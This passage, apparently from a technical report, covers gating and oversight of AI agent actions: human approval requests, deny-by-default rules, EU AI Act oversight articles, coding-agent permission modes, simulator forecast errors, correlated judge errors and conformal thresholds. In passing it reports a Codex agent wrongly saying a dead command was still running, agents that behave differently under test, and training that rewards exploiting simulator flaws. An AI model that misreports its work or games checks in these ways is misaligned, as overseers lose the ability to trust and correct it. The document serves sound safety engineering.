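A reviewer needs to know the exact change, the forecast, the way to undo it and the alternative. For the booking agent's narrower deletion, the request might look like this:

| Part | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Delete 212 reservations where two rows share one payment (rows attached) |
| Forecast | Every payment still has a reservation; the test did not include the partner travel site |
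| Undo | Restore the 212 rows from a snapshot in about five minutes; emails already sent stay sent |
| Alternative | Hide the duplicates for a week, then delete them |

In the original example, the engineer approved the deletion, and the partner's customers then couldn't find their bookings. The forecast row above would have given her a reason to call the partner first. Hiding the duplicates would have caused the same failed look-ups, but she could have undone it immediately.

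IMDA recommends giving reviewers short, clear requests that indicate the risk or include a confidence score, instead of long logs. For high-risk actions, it suggests that the reviewer write a justification before approving or refusing.

A short explanation of a command can leave out important risks. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complicated commands in plain language. In an example that Tencent supplied for the framework, the agent proposes to copy a database into a compressed file named after today's date, and correctly explains that the original database won't change. It doesn't mention that a second run on the same day would overwrite the first backup, or that if the second run failed, it could leave a useless file in place of a good backup. The reviewer therefore needs to see the exact command beside the explanation.

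The gate should also work out an action's effects itself, for example by counting the rows that changed on the database branch. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and an agent that has misunderstood a command will probably describe it wrongly too.

### When nobody answers

IMDA advises denying an action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable, or if the action is new and no approval policy covers it. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the agent could send a request at three in the morning and wait for the deadline to pass.

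Denying an action can also do harm, for instance while an intruder is in the network. People can authorise a limited emergency step in advance, such as disconnecting the affected machine, while still requiring the agent to get approval before erasing it.

Each type of request therefore needs a deadline, a second person to contact and a default. For the booking service, the engineer might have 30 minutes and her manager another 30, after which the request expires and the fixed rules stay in force. If the engineer approves it the next morning, the gate should run the forecast again, because the reservations will have changed overnight. Waiting also reduces uptime unless the agent can do other work in the meantime.

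### What the law and official guidance require

The AI Act regulates whole systems according to their use. The European Commission says in its FAQ that agents are not a separate category, so an agent has to meet the high-risk requirements only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. A system can qualify through its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A hotel-booking agent would probably fall outside Annex III, even if it could delete a large number of reservations.

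Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Apart from the rule on biometric matches, it doesn't require anyone to approve actions beforehand. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The company has to work out what that state is for an agent that has charged a card but not yet reserved the room.

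Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, redundancy measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup policy is one optional way to comply.

Neither article applies yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The law also moves the rules on machinery to a sectoral approach,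 as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so the 2028 date may not settle what applies to an agent that runs a machine.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The narrower definition covers AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or better performance. Under this definition, an AI-based gate that prevents accidents in a chemical plant could be a safety component even if the agent it checks is not, because the agent's only purpose is to raise output.

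Singapore's framework comes closer to a rollback-and-alert design because it recommends that organisations define when an agent needs human approval. People can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it also recommends automatic monitoring alongside human oversight. Since reviewers can become careless, it suggests tracking how often they refuse or change an action and how quickly they answer.

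Partnership on AI puts more weight on automatic monitoring, which either stops the agent or brings in a person. Besides stakes and reversibility, it considers what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that keeps memories between sessions and chooses its own tools needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed procedure, because its failures can be subtler and spread. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents require more than a human in the loop, and treats auditing, live monitoring and steering as separate oversight practices.

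### How two coding agents ask for permission

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That makes it hard to start a long task and walk away, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that some developers turned the checks off altogether. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026 and made available to all users in July, a second model reviews the actions instead.

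Anthropic says that a rule denying an action blocks it in every mode, even when the user has chosen to bypass permission checks. But a rule that requires asking a person first doesn't always lead to a question. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a custom tool "always_ask". A mode that never prompts then denies calls to that tool, but in some other modes, including auto, Claude Code can approve them before the developer's own approval code runs. A company that wants a person to approve every payment therefore has to check the mode as well as the setting.

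In CodeBuddy, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. The agent can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software prompts the user again. In Tencent's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file.

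Both products require approval based mainly on the type of action, which is only a rough guide to how much damage it could do. A shell command can delete a scratch folder or a company's database. Tencent therefore advises stricter settings for projects with access to live systems or secrets, and allows looser ones for prototypes without such access. But the company has to know what the agent can access. The PocketOS founder didn't know what his token allowed, so he could easily have chosen the looser settings for a routine job in a test environment.

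## How far a simulation can be trusted

The booking agent's deletion passed a simulation that modelled payments accurately but left out the partner travel site. Supporters of simulation think engineers can find and label most gaps like this. Those who prefer undo or human judgement suspect that the worst harm comes from what the simulation leaves out. Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone plant study can't settle the question, because the digital twin used by the gate matched the simulated plant exactly.

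### What a simulation starts from and leaves out

A forecast starts from a copy of the state, which goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. While the engineer in the booking example spent twenty minutes reading, customers could still make new bookings. The copy can also be wrong from the start if it relies on the agent's report. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI's Codex coding agent started a command that needed 100 seconds. The command died after 10 to 14 seconds, but the agent reported that it was still running. A simulation based on this report would wrongly model the command as still running and due to produce a result.

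Most copies lack outside services. A language model can imitate them, but it may invent a reply. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that instead looks up each request in a store of recorded calls to real services and returns an error if it finds no equivalent call. An error is more useful to a gate than an invented reply, because the gate can then send the action to a person. But recordings go out of date, and they contain only what the service sent back. A recorded reply might confirm a refund without showing that the customer later disputed the amount.

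Any simulator that learns from records can miss rare events. If something has never happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company with records of 1,000 harmless deletions can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean about one failure a month at ten deletions a day. General training on text doesn't reliably make up for the missing records. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that such training doesn't guarantee good predictions when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way.

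Some simulators also tend to predict that nothing will happen. According to *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), models that predict a program's next screen may reproduce the current screen even when the real screen would change a lot. This error is dangerous for a gate that compares an action with doing nothing, because the two forecasts are the same, the predicted degradation is zero, and the action runs.

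### How accurately language models predict one step

Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, gave 20 models the history of a software session, game or conversation, plus one more action, and asked them to predict the response. The researchers obtained the correct answers by executing the actions. GPT-6 Astra got 49.57% of the 1,632 tasks right, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. On 631 tasks, every model was wrong. The researchers work at Patronus AI, whose own simulator came 19th.

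| What the action changes | Mean success across 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.49% |
| One object that it names | 27.12% |
| Two or more objects that it names | 27.54% |
| At least one object that it doesn't name | 5.10% |

The last row matters most for a gate, because harm often reaches something the command doesn't mention, such as the reservation numbers stored by the partner site. But the 5.10% probably exaggerates how hard such effects are to predict, because nearly all of these tasks are long artificial audits, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. On the 14 tasks in this group that didn't depend on distant history, models succeeded about 40% of the time.

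The failures can be hard to spot, even for a reviewer who checks the arithmetic. In one audit, a request needed enough weighted votes to pass, and the weights depended on a hidden number that earlier actions had set or changed 49 times. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number was 89 and that the request should pass. Grok 4.6 applied the same formulas without a mistake, but it used 262 as the number and wrongly predicted a refusal.

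Accuracy is much higher in small, closed environments. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.83% when predicting the next state of SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, and 73.08% after seeing three examples. On WebShop, an imitation shopping site, models given examples reached only the mid-50s. Open models trained on records of the environment reached 98% on SciWorld, but on calls to software tools their F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented content, was only 49%.

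*R-WoM* (2025) used an easier test, in which models chose between the true next state of a computer task and a similar-looking state from the same session. They chose correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An imperfect simulator can still help an agent choose. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) reports that an agent made better decisions on Microsoft Office tasks when it could simulate several actions and compare them. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) examines whether the simulation itself produces such gains. In that study, a model trained to score actions directly, without predicting a screen, chose better than agents that looked ahead with a simulator. Adding predicted screens helped little once the model had learned to score actions. Both studies measure task performance, so the benefit for preventing harm could be larger or smaller.

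### From one step to fifty

Suppose a simulator predicts each step with 98% accuracy, as the trained models did on SciWorld, and that its errors are independent. The probability that a forecast of *n* steps is right throughout is

0.98ⁿ

If a simulator predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every step right is about 90% for five steps, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. To get 50 steps right nine times out of ten, it would need an accuracy of about 99.8% per step.

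Real errors are rarely independent. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so one mistake can make later ones more likely. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, therefore warns against inferring long-range reliability from accuracy on single steps. Errors can also cluster in a few sessions. A simulator that is wrong at every step in 2% of sessions and never wrong in the others is 98% accurate per step, and it also gets 98% of 50-step sessions entirely right. Some errors also don't matter, such as the wrong colour for a button. The formula shows how fast reliability can fall, but measuring the actual decline for a particular simulator requires a test over many steps. *GUI-CC* (2026) proposes such a test for simulated phone screens. It feeds each prediction back in as the next state and checks whether a recorded series of actions can still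 continue.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* measured forecasts of risk up to six actions ahead, using seven models and recordings of real runs. Several models missed many more risky actions when forecasting beyond the current action, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these misses because most actions are harmless. In the booking service, a simulator that labeled all 10,000 daily actions safe would be right 99.9% of the time but miss all ten harmful ones. Anyone choosing a simulator for a gate should therefore check what share of harmful actions it catches at each number of actions ahead.

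Looking further ahead also means predicting what the agent will do next. The Simplex designs mostly avoid this, because only the first step of their forecasts depends on the agent.

### Why the plan with the best forecast may be a bad one

Comparing more plans makes it more likely that the simulator will make a bad one look acceptable. Suppose every plan for clearing the duplicate reservations would really leave 0.15% of payments without a booking, which is above the 0.1% threshold, and the forecasts have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. Since the plans are equally bad, the one with the best forecast is the one whose error most understates the percentage. A single plan has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the threshold. The chance that at least one plan appears to meet it is 50% with four plans and 97% with 20.

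Letting an agent try again after each refusal can have the same effect as a search, even if nobody thinks of it as one. A longer search is also more likely to include a good plan, and it helps as long as the real differences between plans are large compared with the simulator's errors.

Training an agent inside a simulator involves a much longer search. Saban and colleagues warn that if the simulator has errors the agent can exploit, training will reward the agent for exploiting them.

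*Look Before You Restore* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts in a system that repairs damaged photographs. The agent chooses among tools that remove defects such as haze, noise and blur, and a neural network predicts what each tool would do to the image. On 160 damaged images, the tool with the best overall forecast made the image measurably worse in 42.5% of cases, compared with 55.7% for a tool chosen at random. A simple rule, which identified the main defect and used the tool with the best record on it, made the image worse in 35.6% of cases. The rule and the forecasts differed by only 11 images, so the rule may not really be better. Even the tools that the network rated least likely to do harm made the image worse about 30% of the time.

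### When related models make the same mistakes

A gate may use one model to simulate an action and another to judge the result. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. But if their errors are correlated, so that the judge misses 60% of the harmful actions the simulator missed, 6% get past both.

The photograph study includes a small measurement of this effect. After a tool runs, a separate network, the verifier, compares the image before and after, then keeps the result or rolls it back. In one test, Zhang and colleagues supplied accurate labels of each image's defects and allowed one attempt per image. The simulator's first choice did harm in 26 of the 160 cases, and the verifier passed 16 of them. The simple rule's first choice did harm in 74 cases, and the verifier passed only 8. The verifier was much worse at catching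 the simulator's mistakes than the simple rule's, even though it was trained separately from the simulator and shared no parameters with it.

Twenty-six cases are very few, and the 160 images came from only 20 originals. The networks were also small and built for photographs, so the 16 out of 26 is not evidence of the rate for language models. Part of the difference may arise simply because the simulator had already avoided many bad choices, leaving ones that were harder for any verifier to recognise.

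Language models share mistakes, though the evidence comes from exam-style questions and judging text, not from forecasting actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

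Using a judge from a different company may help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. This conflicts with the 2025 result on developers, perhaps because the 2026 study tested a different task, judging which of two answers people prefer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of model, designed for grading, tended to be wrong about the same pieces of work. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was shared training, over-literal reading or disagreement among the human graders.

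### Agents that behave differently in a test

An agent may behave differently in a test than in real use, even without any intention to deceive. For example, a test database might contain 50 tidy invented customers, while the real one has 200,000 records full of misspelt names. The problem is larger when the agent works through a whole task in a simulation and engineers take the result as a sample of its behaviour. A gate that tests one fixed command is less affected, because the same command then runs on the live system.

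An agent that continues to learn while a gate overrides it may also change in response. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that this depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of action *a* in state *s* as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every possible next action *a*′, including those the gate would override. Because the equation doesn't include the gate, the agent eventually learns the same policy it would learn without one.

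Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward. Overriding an action changes the reward, so the resulting policy adapts to the gate. A third method, Sarsa, updates its value estimates using one particular next action instead of the best one. The agent learns to ignore the gate if the developer feeds in the action it chose, but may adapt to the gate if the developer feeds in the action that ran.

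An agent that ignores overrides is easier to supervise, but Langlois and Everitt point out that it also won't learn to avoid damaging itself. Their proofs describe what the algorithms learn in the long run in environments with a finite number of states, so engineers can't use them to predict how a particular language-model agent will respond to a gate. The proofs do show that a forecast of an agent's behaviour can go out of date if the agent is still learning, so after adding or changing a gate, engineers would have to retest such an agent with the gate in place.

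### How supporters of simulation reply

Supporters of simulation accept most of these problems but argue for using it more carefully. One remedy is to forecast a few steps, act, and then forecast again, so that errors have less time to build up. When Zhang and colleagues extended their forecasts from one step to two, they did not reduce the number of harmful choices, which went from 25 to 28 out of 160.

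A short forecast can stop before the harm appears. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database migration that does its damage one or two steps later. In a test from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, knowing an action's exact immediate result was no better for safety than having an imperfect forecast that looked further ahead. Researchers got the exact results by trying each proposed action in a restored sandbox. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, this method scored 84.7 out of 100 for safety, while a language model's forecasts, which also covered later risks, scored 85.1.

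Copying the live state just before each forecast deals with stale data, and the gate should read that state from the system itself. In the Codex example, the operating system could have confirmed that the command was no longer running. The photograph system similarly re-examines the real image after every change it keeps. But a fresh copy still omits whatever the old one did, such as the partner site.

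Several simulators can also check one another, and the gate can send an action to a person when they disagree. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) describes a robot system that combines three predictors, each trained from a different random starting point but on the same data. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. If *k* simulators have errors of the same typical size σ, and any two have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

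σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

Averaging three simulators with independent errors is 42% more accurate than using one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the gain is only 14%, and even an unlimited number of simulators would raise it to just 23%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges and recommends measuring their shared errors on the outputs that a search actually selects. For a gate, that means testing the simulators on the plans that get selected as well as typical ones. A database branch and a language model are probably a better pair than two language models, because the branch runs real code and should fail for different reasons.

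The most direct remedy is to record each forecast and compare it with what happened. *From Word to World* turns a comparison of this kind into a ratio:

consistency = (real success rate of plans made in the simulator) / (success rate of an agent working in the real environment)

If an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks in the real environment and its simulated plans succeed at 54% when carried out in that environment, the ratio is 0.9. A gate's records can also show how large a margin for error its threshold needs.

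Counting rule violations is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, inverting the forecasts in the Qwen tests raised the safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 but cut task completion from 82.4 to 13.7. The agent probably broke fewer rules mainly because it got so little done.

The records have a gap too, because a refused action never runs and nobody learns whether the refusal was right. Engineers can try a sample of refused commands on a restored copy, but that only checks one simulation against another. Evidence also builds up fastest for the actions that worry engineers least. The booking service could compare thousands of forecasts of date changes with the actual results within a week, but it may move to a new payment provider only once.

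## Where to set the degradation threshold

In the booking example, the gate blocked the first deletion because it would have left 0.6% of payments without a reservation, and the company had set the degradation threshold at 0.1 percentage points. Whether that threshold is sensible depends on what the gate compares the forecast with, and on how much harm it does by wrongly blocking an action or wrongly allowing one.

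### Four baselines for one repair

Suppose a fault is corrupting records in the booking service, so that only 98% of booking look-ups succeed. If nobody acts, the figure will fall to 95% within half an hour. The script that currently deals with such faults would hold it at 97.5%, and the agent proposes a repair that would hold it at 97%. With a threshold of 0.1 points, the decision depends entirely on the baseline:

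| Baseline | Level | Agent's repair compared with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 96% | 1 point above | Run |
| State before the action | 98% | 1 point worse | Refuse |
| Present controller (the script) | 97.5% | 0.5 points worse | Refuse |
| Doing nothing | 95% | 2 points better | Run |

A fixed limit suits a physical maximum, such as the pressure a vessel can withstand, but here it would let an agent lower a healthy service from 99.9% to 96.1%. The state before the action is the easiest baseline to use because it needs no simulation. But *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests agents for unwanted side effects, points out that this baseline counts every natural change as a side effect. The cloud-repair example had the same problem.

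The choice between the last two rows depends on what happens after a refusal. Refusing the agent gains half a point if the script takes over, but loses two points if nothing does. The gate should therefore normally compare an action with what would actually replace it.

Doing nothing can be a dangerous baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably ends in a crash. Almost any manoeuvre looks acceptable compared with a crash, so engineers have to design a safe default for the comparison. The paper describes this as an open problem for tasks that need continuous control.

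The point at which "doing nothing" begins also matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) studies agents trained with a penalty for changing their surroundings, and distinguishes a baseline of doing nothing since the start from one of doing nothing instead of the latest action. Under the first baseline, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back, because the vase would have fallen off if the agent had done nothing. The second baseline removes that incentive, but Lindner and colleagues show that it can also remove the agent's reason to prevent delayed damage from its own earlier actions. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalised once for the draught that will knock over a vase, whether or not it then closes the door.

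For a gate, the second baseline has another weakness. If each action is compared only with the moment before it, 50 actions that each lower performance by 0.09 points all pass a threshold of 0.1, but together they lower it by 4.5 points. The gate can prevent this by also limiting the total degradation since a fixed point, such as the start of the day.

In a busy system, doing nothing can lead to different outcomes because customers arrive at random. Two simulations of the same half-hour might end with 94.6% and 95.3% of look-ups succeeding. A gate that simulated each option only once could block an action over a 0.7-point difference that the action didn't cause. *SafeLife 1.0* accounts for this randomness by sampling many outcomes with and without the agent's actions and comparing the two distributions. A coarse measure also helps, because the share of successful look-ups varies much less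 than the list of which guest gets which room, but it can hide harm to a few people.

### Harm to a few people

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), the original plan for the gatekeeper, gives an example of a safety specification that looks for harm to individuals. Slightly condensed, it reads:

E_ω∼Ω [ ∃*v*: Harmed(*v*, AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*, DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one possible outcome of everything unknown, such as the weather or which pump fails, and Ω is the distribution of those outcomes. The gatekeeper runs its model of the world twice with the same ω, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a controller that does nothing. It then checks whether at least one person *v* (∃ means "there exists") is harmed in the first run and (∧) not (¬) in the second. The bracket equals 1 if such a person exists and 0 otherwise, so its average over all the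 possible outcomes, E, is the probability that such a person exists. The specification requires that probability to be below one in 10,000.

This rule can be very strict because benefits to one person can't make up for harm to another. Suppose an AI traffic controller cuts a city's accidents from 100 a year to 50. Because it changes who is on which road at what time, some of the 50 victims would almost certainly have been unharmed without it, so the controller fails the test. The rule is lenient where doing nothing is disastrous, because it ignores anyone who would have been hurt either way. It also doesn't specify what period the limit covers. If the booking service applied the limit separately to each of its 10,000 daily actions, it could harm somebody about once a day and still comply.

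An average can completely miss harm to some users if others gain as much. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes a test in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users, and half of each group clicks. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and put off the other half. Nobody can observe the same user under both versions, so it's impossible to tell which happened even with unlimited data, except in special cases.

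The data can still set limits. If μ₀ is the success rate without the change and μ₁ is the rate with it, the share of people harmed is

at least max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) and at most min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

In the click example, that means anywhere from 0% to 50%. Kallus shows that dividing people into groups by what the company knows about them narrows the range. Suppose 10,000 customers look up their bookings, 100 of them through the partner travel site. Before a change, all 100 partner customers and 9,800 of the other 9,900 succeed. After it, none of the partner customers succeed and all the others do. The overall success rate is 99% both times, so the degradation is zero, and from the overall figures the company can tell only that the change harmed between 0% and 1% of customers. With separate figures for the two groups, it can tell that the change harmed exactly 1%, all of them partner customers.

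A simulation can run both versions for the same person, so it can calculate the probability in ARIA's formula directly. But real outcomes can't fully confirm the answer, because two models may fit all the available data equally well and still give different estimates of how many people the agent harms.

### False alarms and misses

For a given measure and baseline, a lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. The table compares two gates on the booking agent's 10,000 daily actions, ten of which are harmful.

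| | Strict gate | Looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 95% (9.5 a day) | 80% (8 a day) |
| Harmless actions stopped | 2% (about 200 a day) | 0.2% (about 20 a day) |
| Alarms a day | About 209 | About 28 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 29% |

The strict gate stops 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, but more than 19 in 20 of its alarms are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. For half its alarms to be real, it would have to stop fewer than one in a thousand harmless actions.

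The strict gate can be a good choice even if few of its alarms are real. It stops 1.5 more harmful actions a day than the looser gate but raises about 180 more false alarms, or 120 for each extra harmful action stopped. If a false alarm costs $20, the strict gate is the better choice when a missed harmful action costs more than about $2,400, assuming that whoever handles the alarms decides correctly. If a miss costs only $50, as the reversible mistakes did in the case for undo, even the looser gate just breaks even, because it prevents $400 of damage a day and causes $400 in false-alarm costs.

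If the gate can estimate the probability *p* that a particular action is harmful, the same reasoning gives a threshold directly. With *M* as the cost of a miss and *F* as the cost of a false alarm, the gate should stop the action if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For *F* = $20 and *M* = $2,400, that is about 0.8%. If the possible loss is $1 million, it falls to 0.002%, so it may be right for a gate to stop an action that is almost certainly harmless.

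The consequences of a wrong decision differ between actions, which is a good reason to have more than one threshold. Suppose 200 of the daily actions are deletions, including four of the ten harmful actions. Applying the strict setting to deletions and the looser one to everything else stops 8.6 harmful actions a day and about 24 harmless ones. Compared with using the looser setting throughout, this adds about six false alarms for each extra harmful action stopped, instead of the 120 added by using the strict setting throughout, because harmful actions are much more common among deletions.

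### A margin for forecast error

A forecast of 0.08 points of degradation is below the threshold of 0.1, but the actual degradation may be 0.15. The gate can allow for this by adding a margin to every forecast. Split conformal prediction calculates the margin from past forecast errors, without assuming how those errors are distributed.

Suppose the company has 99 past actions for which it knows both the forecast and the actual degradation, and the forecasting model wasn't trained on any of them. It accepts a 5% chance that the real degradation will exceed the forecast plus the margin. The procedure is:

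1. For each action, subtract the forecast from the actual degradation. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th smallest as the margin. In general, with *n* errors and an error budget α, take number ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Run a new action only if its forecast plus the margin is within the threshold.

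If the 95th smallest error is 0.06 points, the gate runs only actions with a forecast of 0.04 or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why the method works. If the new action resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest.

A small budget α requires a large number *n* of past errors. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the condition ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ ≤ *n*, which means at least 19 past errors for a 5% budget, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for ARIA's one in 10,000.

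The 5% budget is also a share of all proposed actions, which makes it a weaker guarantee than it may seem. In the booking service, a gate that approved everything would approve a harmful action only 0.1% of the time, well within the budget. To guarantee an improvement on having no gate, the company would need a budget below 0.1%, which requires more than 999 past errors. The share of harmful actions among those approved can also be much higher than 5%. If the gate approves only a tenth of all proposals, a 5% budget would allow half of the approved actions to be harmful.

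### When past and future differ

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one would have been equally likely to occur in any order. A change of payment provider breaks this assumption. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) calculates how much accuracy a gate can lose as a result. The method gives each past case a weight, and the chance that the margin is large enough is at least

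1 − α − Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of past case *i*, and *d*ᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the pattern of errors would change if that case and the new one swapped places. If the sum is 0.1, a 95% guarantee falls to 85%. Giving recent cases more weight helps if they are more like the new one. But engineers usually don't know the values of *d*ᵢ, so the formula is better at explaining the loss than at predicting it.

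Even if nothing changes over time, a margin that is right on average can be wrong for one kind of action. Suppose the 99 past cases are 95 date changes with small errors and four deletions with large ones. The 95th smallest error is then the largest date-change error, so the margin is almost always enough for date changes and almost never enough for deletions. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes the same point about groups of people in surveys. The company can calculate a separate margin for deletions, but with a 5% budget it needs at least 19 past deletions to do so.

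Choosing the action after seeing the forecasts also breaks the guarantee, for the same reason that searching for plans did in the previous section. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem when a company replaces a safe old policy with a new one that performs better but is untested. The method compares how likely each policy is to choose a given action, using the old policy as the baseline. Suppose the old policy answers 10% of complaints with a full refund and the new one would do so for 40%. Each past full refund then counts four times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The method caps the ratio between the new and old probabilities, and a cap of 2 would limit full refunds to roughly 20% of complaints.

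To choose the cap, the software starts with a setting that keeps the new policy close to the old one, then raises it step by step. It stops when a setting exceeds the user's risk tolerance, even if a higher one looks safe. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that couldn't be made. The method requires knowing how likely each policy is to choose each action, and it assumes that the environment doesn't change.

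### How OpenTwin sets its limits

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to mobile networks, where conditions change constantly. In the open networks it covers, an operator can install control apps from other companies, such as an energy-saving app that switches off radio cells with little traffic. If the app switches off the wrong cells, neighbouring cells become overloaded. Before an action runs, OpenTwin tests it in a digital twin of the network.

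The operator sets two allowed error rates in advance. One limits how often the software rebuilds the twin unnecessarily, and the other limits how often the real outcome falls outside the range the twin predicted. With these rates set, the operator doesn't have to guess how many percentage points of error are too many.

The software works in a loop:

1. It infers simulator settings from the live measurements and builds the twin. It then keeps correcting the twin's output as new measurements arrive, which cut the median error from between 14% and 35% to between 3% and 7% in networks of different sizes.
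2. It calculates a deviation score, a weighted average of the percentage errors across all measures.
3. A detector decides from these scores whether the twin is out of date and needs rebuilding.
4. When an app proposes an action, a fast model predicts the outcome and adds a range around it. The action may run only if the whole range is within the safe region. If no action passes, the network stays as it is.
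5. After the decision, the software compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the width of the range.

The detector in step 3 keeps a running score, *E*, which starts at 1. If *z* is how many standard deviations the latest deviation is above normal, the detector multiplies *E* by

exp(δ*z* − δ²/2)

where δ is the size of shift it is looking for. The real detector averages over several values of δ. With δ = 1, an ordinary reading (*z* = 0) multiplies the score by about 0.6, and a reading of *z* = 2 multiplies it by about 4.5. The alarm goes off when *E* reaches 1 divided by the budget, so with a budget of one in 1,000, five readings of *z* = 2 in a row are enough. While the twin is accurate, the expected value of *E* never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however often the software checks.

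Most alarms don't keep false alarms within the set limit when the data is checked repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues ran detectors on 5,000 readings with no real change, each with a false-alarm limit of 5%. A standard statistical test, repeated at every reading, raised a false alarm in 51% of runs, compared with 2.3% for OpenTwin's detector.

For the admission rule in step 4, the operator's safe region capped the load on a cell at 50% and set a minimum signal quality. Suppose load is the only measure and the range is 10% either side of the prediction. The gate allows an action with a predicted load of 44%, since the actual load could be as high as 48.4%, but blocks one with a predicted load of 47%, since the load could reach 51.7%.

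Step 5 adjusts the width, *q*, after every decision:

new *q* = max{0, *q* + γ(miss − α)}

"Miss" is 1 if the real outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the budget and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, a miss widens the range by 0.9 and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so the width settles where about one outcome in ten is a miss. This works in the long run even if past and future differ, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed margin, but the range can be slow to adjust. In simulated runs with changing conditions, it contained the real outcome only 84% of the time against a target of 90%. The range needed to widen by 3.5 points or more, but could widen by at most 1.75 in the 27 to 35 decisions of each run.

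Few unsafe actions got through despite this shortfall, because the gate had already blocked most of the actions whose outcomes it predicted badly. In the worst scenario with changing conditions, with a budget of 5%, it wrongly approved an action in 0.16% of decisions. An app with no gate broke the safety limits in 11.1% of decisions under changing conditions and 34.6% under stable ones.

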